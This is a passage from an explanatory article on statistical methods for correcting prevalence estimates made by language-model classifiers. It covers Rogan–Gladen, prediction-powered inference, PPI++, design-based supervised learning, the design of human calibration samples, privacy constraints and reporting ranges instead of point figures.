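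The Rogan–Gladen estimator assumes that the classifier has these error rates on the conversations under study, but researchers only have estimates of them. Suppose they estimated the specificity from 500 conversations outside the category, and the classifier wrongly flagged 5. That gives a false positive rate of 1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.3% to 2.3%.

| False positive rate | Corrected prevalence |
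|---:|---:|
| 0.3% | 1.0% |
| 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 1.18% | 0% |
| 2.3% | −1.3% |

A negative prevalence is impossible, so the last row only shows that the false positive rate can't be that high. The test is still consistent with any prevalence from zero to 1%, which is five times the true figure. Testing more members of the category would hardly help, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the false positive rate. For this reason, Dobi and colleagues size Pinterest's human validation by the number of non-violating items it needs. They normally publish the uncorrected figure and correct it once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence.

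The estimator also fails if the classifier flags nothing. Zhang and colleagues point out that the formula gives zero or less for the batch in which their automated gate flagged no failures, although human reviewers had confirmed 23 defects.

### Adding the average human correction

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a method that doesn't need sensitivity or specificity. People label a random sample of the corpus, and researchers add the average difference between the human and classifier labels to the classifier's overall result:

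corrected prevalence = apparent prevalence in the corpus + average of (human label − classifier label) in the sample

Suppose a classifier marks 12.5% of a million messages as tutoring requests. People label a random sample of 1,000 messages and find 110 tutoring requests, while the classifier had marked 140 in the same sample. The classifier overcounted by 3 percentage points in the sample, so subtracting 3 points from 12.5% gives a corrected share of 9.5%.

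The correction works no matter how poor the classifier is, as long as the sample is random and the human labels are correct. If the classifier flags nothing, the formula returns the share that people found in the sample.

In the example, the sample happened to contain more messages that look like tutoring to the classifier than the corpus does (14.0% compared with 12.5%). The human figure of 11% is therefore probably a little high, but subtracting the full 1.5 points overcorrects, because the classifier is often wrong. *PPI++* (2023) introduced a tuning parameter, *λ*, that sets how much of the gap to use:

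corrected prevalence = human share in the sample + *λ* × (classifier's share in the corpus − classifier's share in the sample)

With *λ* = 1 this is the original method, and with *λ* = 0 it ignores the classifier. For the tutoring classifier, the estimate is most precise when *λ* is about 0.62, which gives 10.1%.

Researchers also need to keep the calibration sample separate from the labels they use to develop the prompt. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the method is valid only if the predictions were made independently of the data used for the correction. If researchers tune the prompt on the calibration sample, the classifier will make fewer errors on that sample than on the rest of the corpus, and the correction will be too small. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text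 Annotation*, suggest using 10% to 20% of the human labels to develop prompts, 40% to 60% to choose among them, and 20% to 30% only for the final test.

### How many labels a correction needs

Chen and colleagues derived the variance of each estimator, which lets us calculate how many human labels each one needs. For the table, we assume a random calibration sample and a corpus so large that its sampling error is negligible. "Within" refers to a 95% margin of error.

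| Method | Tutoring (10%), within 1 point | Rare category (0.2%), within 0.1 points |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human labels alone | 3,500 | 7,700 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 4,000 | 49,000 |
| Original prediction-powered inference | 2,500 | 39,000 |
| PPI++ | 1,900 | 6,600 |

For tutoring, PPI++ needs a little more than half as many human labels as human labeling alone. For the rare category, it needs only about 14% fewer, because most of the classifier's flags are wrong and therefore provide little information about which conversations belong in the category.

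With a random calibration sample, Rogan–Gladen does worse than using the human labels alone. It uses those labels only to estimate the classifier's error rates and ignores how many category members people found. The original prediction-powered method is also much worse than human labels alone for the rare category, because it always applies the full correction. Poor predictions don't bias it, but they can make it less precise.

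For planning a study, *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with an R package that carries out calculations of this kind.

### Sampling flagged conversations more heavily

The rare category needs so many labels because almost every conversation in a random sample is easy to exclude. Researchers can learn more by having people read a larger share of the conversations the model flagged, as long as they weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

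In a corpus of 100,000 conversations, a classifier flags 1,178, of which 180 belong to the category, and misses another 20. Suppose people read 300 flagged conversations and 3,000 unflagged ones. If they confirm 46 of the flagged ones (15%), the flagged group contains about 180 members, give or take 48. If they find no members among the unflagged ones, then by the rule of three, the classifier missed at most about 99. The true prevalence is then between roughly 0.13% and 0.33%. This estimate requires 3,300 labels instead of 6,600 or more.

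The unflagged group still limits precision. Each conversation read from that group represents about 33 others, so finding one missed case in the sample would raise the estimate by 0.03 percentage points.

Pinterest uses the same principle to select the items that its language model labels. Dobi and colleagues give content a higher chance of selection if it has more views and a higher risk score from existing safety models, then weight each item by the inverse of that chance. In three policy areas, using the scores raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. In a simulation, moderate use of the scores narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. With very heavy use, a fifth of the sampled items were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with moderate use because a few items with very large weights dominated the estimate.

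### Correcting a regression

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed design-based supervised learning for studies that use labels as the outcome of a regression. Researchers choose each item's chance of receiving a human label, *π*, which can differ between items. They then replace every classifier label with a corrected value, called a pseudo-outcome:

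pseudo-outcome = *g* + (*R* / *π*) × (*Y* − *g*)

Here *Y* is the human label, *g* is a prediction of *Y*, and *R* is 1 if people labeled the item and 0 if they didn't. A statistical model predicts *Y* from the classifier's label and other features of the item. Researchers train the model on human labels from other parts of the data, so that no item's own label influences its prediction.

Suppose *g* is 0.6 for a conversation with a 1% chance of human review. If nobody reviews it, its pseudo-outcome is 0.6. If someone reviews it and finds that it belongs in the category, its pseudo-outcome is 0.6 + 100 × 0.4 = 40.6. That value makes no sense for a single conversation, but the reviewed conversation stands in for about 100 similar ones that nobody read, and the pseudo-outcomes average out to the human labels. The researchers then run their regression on the pseudo-outcomes as usual.

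Correcting estimates with human labels can fix errors that differ between groups. In an earlier example, a chatbot completed 80% of tasks in short conversations and 60% in long ones, but the classifier's estimates were 74% and 78%, which made long conversations look more successful. With 500 random human labels for each length, reviewers would find a success rate about 6 points higher than the classifier's in short conversations and about 18 points lower in long ones. After correction, the estimated success rate would be 20 points lower in long conversations than in short ones, with a margin of error of about 5 points.

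The method requires correct human labels and a known *π* above zero for every item, but it makes no assumption about the classifier. Egami and colleagues tested it on existing text datasets with 100 human labels each. On a misinformation dataset, a language model's labels were 78% accurate, and the category shares estimated from them were off by 9 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval contained the true value less than 1% of the time. After correction, the average bias was close to zero and the interval contained the true value 96% of the time. The estimate was still imprecise, with a typical error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 from the human labels alone.

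Errors in explanatory variables need their own correction. According to Fang and colleagues, the R packages dsl and pspa can correct both outcomes and explanatory variables, while ppi_py, a Python package for prediction-powered inference, corrects only outcomes.

### Precision in practice

Chen and colleagues proved that, in large samples, PPI++ with the best *λ* is the most precise of these estimators of a percentage, followed by the original prediction-powered method and then Rogan–Gladen. They compared the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two replies. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 predicted the votes for three pairs of models, and the researchers used a random tenth of the human votes as the calibration sample. The 90% intervals for a model's win rate were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with the original method and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen.

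The classifier's predictions were poor, with *J* between 0.14 and 0.46. Each calibration sample had only 41 to 49 votes, but by the standard formula those votes alone would give an interval about 24 to 26 points wide. Using the classifier therefore brought no visible improvement in this test, even with the best correction.

Corrected estimates can be more accurate if the classifier reports a probability for each category instead of a single label. Wang and Li compared probabilities with single labels on three datasets of news sentences, online comments and protest reports. With human correction, probabilities reduced the typical error in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by 3.4% to 20.8% for a simple prediction-powered method and by 0.6% to 4.1% for design-based supervised learning. At small labeling budgets, researchers could reach the same accuracy with up to about 12% fewer human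 labels. Without human labels, probabilities did better than single labels in only five of the nine combinations.

Their results also show that a correction can increase error. For the protest reports, the models' uncorrected labels had a typical error of 3.4 to 4.0 points. Design-based supervised learning with 450 human labels had an error of 4.3 to 4.4 points, because the bias it removed was smaller than the noise the human labels added. But researchers with only uncorrected labels couldn't have known that their error was so small. The corrected intervals contained the right answer about 94% to 95% of the time.

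### One calibration sample for several groups

Estimating error rates once and applying them to every language, month or model saves money on human labels, but it can produce badly wrong results. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used language models to judge whether Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 had answered test questions correctly. In biology, Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. With Mistral Large as the judge and one calibration set for both models, the Rogan–Gladen correction put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from −49 to −19.

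The judge's *J* was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Dividing by *J* magnifies any mistake in the assumed error rates, and here the mistake was large because the judge's error rates differed so much between the two models. Using separate calibration sets removed the false certainty, but the Rogan–Gladen interval then ran from −64 to +53. PPI++ estimated the gap at about 15 points, which was in the right direction but too large. A small *J* affects PPI++ less because the best *λ* is then also small, so the estimate relies mostly on the human labels.

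Smaller differences in error rates can cause a similar problem. In the earlier example of two languages with equal rates of anger, the classifier reported 6.4% and 8.75%. Correcting both figures with the first language's error rates gives 5% and 7.7%, which widens the false gap from 2.35 points to about 2.7.

Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each group, with a confidence interval for the difference. A clear difference means the groups shouldn't share a correction, but failing to find one doesn't make sharing safe. In mathematics, the interval for the difference in *J* included zero, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 9 points behind when the two models were practically tied.

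Calibrating each group separately requires enough labels in every group. Crayton tested prompts about invented cities, films and scientists, with 48 calibration replies per prompt. The automatic scorer's rate of unsupported claims was 11.3 percentage points higher after a prompt that insisted the invented subject existed than after a neutral one. Correcting each prompt's rate separately with Rogan–Gladen reduced the difference to 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7, too wide to show whether the insistent prompt had any effect.

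When the model that supplied the reference labels rated all 600 replies in the comparison, the difference was 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8. The correction had moved the estimate in the right direction, but too far. Crayton recommends labeling matched replies from both prompts directly when possible.

### Which human standard the correction uses

A correction moves an estimate toward the human labels, so it can't settle a disagreement about what the category means. *AraCrypto-ML* (2026) labeled Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency and applied the Rogan–Gladen correction. A language model classified 23.3% of posts as educational. The corrected share was 19.5% with the agreed human labels as the reference, 12.7% with the first annotator's labels and 24.0% with the second's. The first annotator had placed far more posts in "Other/Unclear".

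*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) addresses ordinary mistakes by annotators. Researchers send a random sample of the human-labeled items to adjudicators, again with known probabilities, and use the results to correct the human labels before using those labels to correct the model's. This helps if adjudicators can establish a right answer. In the "Hi" conversations, two annotators applied different definitions of a completed task, so adjudication would just enforce the adjudicators' definition.

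### When nobody may read the conversations

All of these methods need people to label some of the target conversations, which a company's privacy rules may forbid. This is the strongest objection to them, and Egami and colleagues exclude cases where documents from the target population aren't available for annotation.

Researchers can borrow error rates from public or synthetic conversations, but they must then rely on the transport assumption again. Fiedler shows that PPI++ turns into the Rogan–Gladen estimator when its calibration sample comes from a different source, so it is no longer more robust. For a common category, borrowed rates may still be good enough. If the tutoring classifier's sensitivity is 75% on the logs instead of the 80% measured elsewhere, the corrected share is 9.3% instead of 10%. For the rare category, a specificity of 98.8% instead of 99% more than doubles the corrected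 share, from 0.2% to 0.42%, and no test on substitute conversations can establish the specificity on the logs to within 0.2 percentage points.

Asking users for permission gives researchers labels from the right product and period. But people who refuse have no chance of being in the calibration sample, which violates the requirement that *π* be above zero for everyone. The correction is then valid only for the users who agreed. If they account for 80% of conversations and their corrected tutoring share is 10%, the overall share could be anywhere from 8% to 28%. Researchers can narrow this range by assuming that the classifier makes the same errors on both groups. They can also estimate each user's probability of agreeing, but Egami and colleagues' guarantee covers only known probabilities.

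Of these replies, only review by authorized staff fully meets the methods' requirements. Other organizations review sensitive material this way. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) used human review to correct a model's labels for 2,977 UK police incident logs. The correction lowered the estimated share of incidents with signs of substance misuse from 12.8% to 5.0% (interval 3.7% to 6.5%) and the share with signs of mental ill health from 29.4% to 22.9%. Pinterest sends a random part of its daily sample to trained reviewers and keeps the data in access-controlled tables with time limits.

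For tutoring, about 1,900 labeled messages would be enough, which would take roughly 30 hours at a minute each. The loss of privacy is a bigger concern, because a random sample includes people whom nobody suspects of anything, and some of their messages will be intimate. A company could reasonably decide that measuring how often people use the chatbot for tutoring doesn't justify reading such messages, but that measuring how many users are suicidal does. Unfortunately, the rare categories with the strongest case for review also need the most labels.

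### Publishing a range instead

If a company rules out any reading, it can still publish the true values that would be consistent with plausible error rates. Outsiders can do the same for a figure that is already public. The OpenAI study reported that 27% of ChatGPT messages in June 2025 were related to work. Suppose the classifier finds between 70% and 95% of work messages and wrongly includes between 0% and 10% of the others. These limits are assumptions, not measurements. The Rogan–Gladen formula then gives:

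| Sensitivity | No false positives | 5% false positive rate | 10% false positive rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 70% | 39% | 34% | 28% |
| 80% | 34% | 29% | 24% |
| 95% | 28% | 24% | 20% |

The true work share would be between 20% and 39%, a far wider range than the sampling error suggests. Work is still a minority of use everywhere in the table. Its share has also still fallen since June 2024, when the reported share was 47%. The same limits put the true share at that time between 44% and 67%, so it fell by about 5 points or more even if the error rates changed between the two dates.

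A range is only as credible as the limits assumed for the error, and someone who wants a narrow range can choose limits that produce one. Publishing the whole table lets readers discard the rows they find implausible. Some findings don't hold even under modest limits. When Crayton allowed for an error of up to 5 percentage points in each prompt's rate, only one of three comparisons kept its direction.

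Ranges are least useful for rare categories, because even a tiny false positive rate could account for every flag. Someone has to read at least some of the flagged conversations to rule out a true prevalence of zero.
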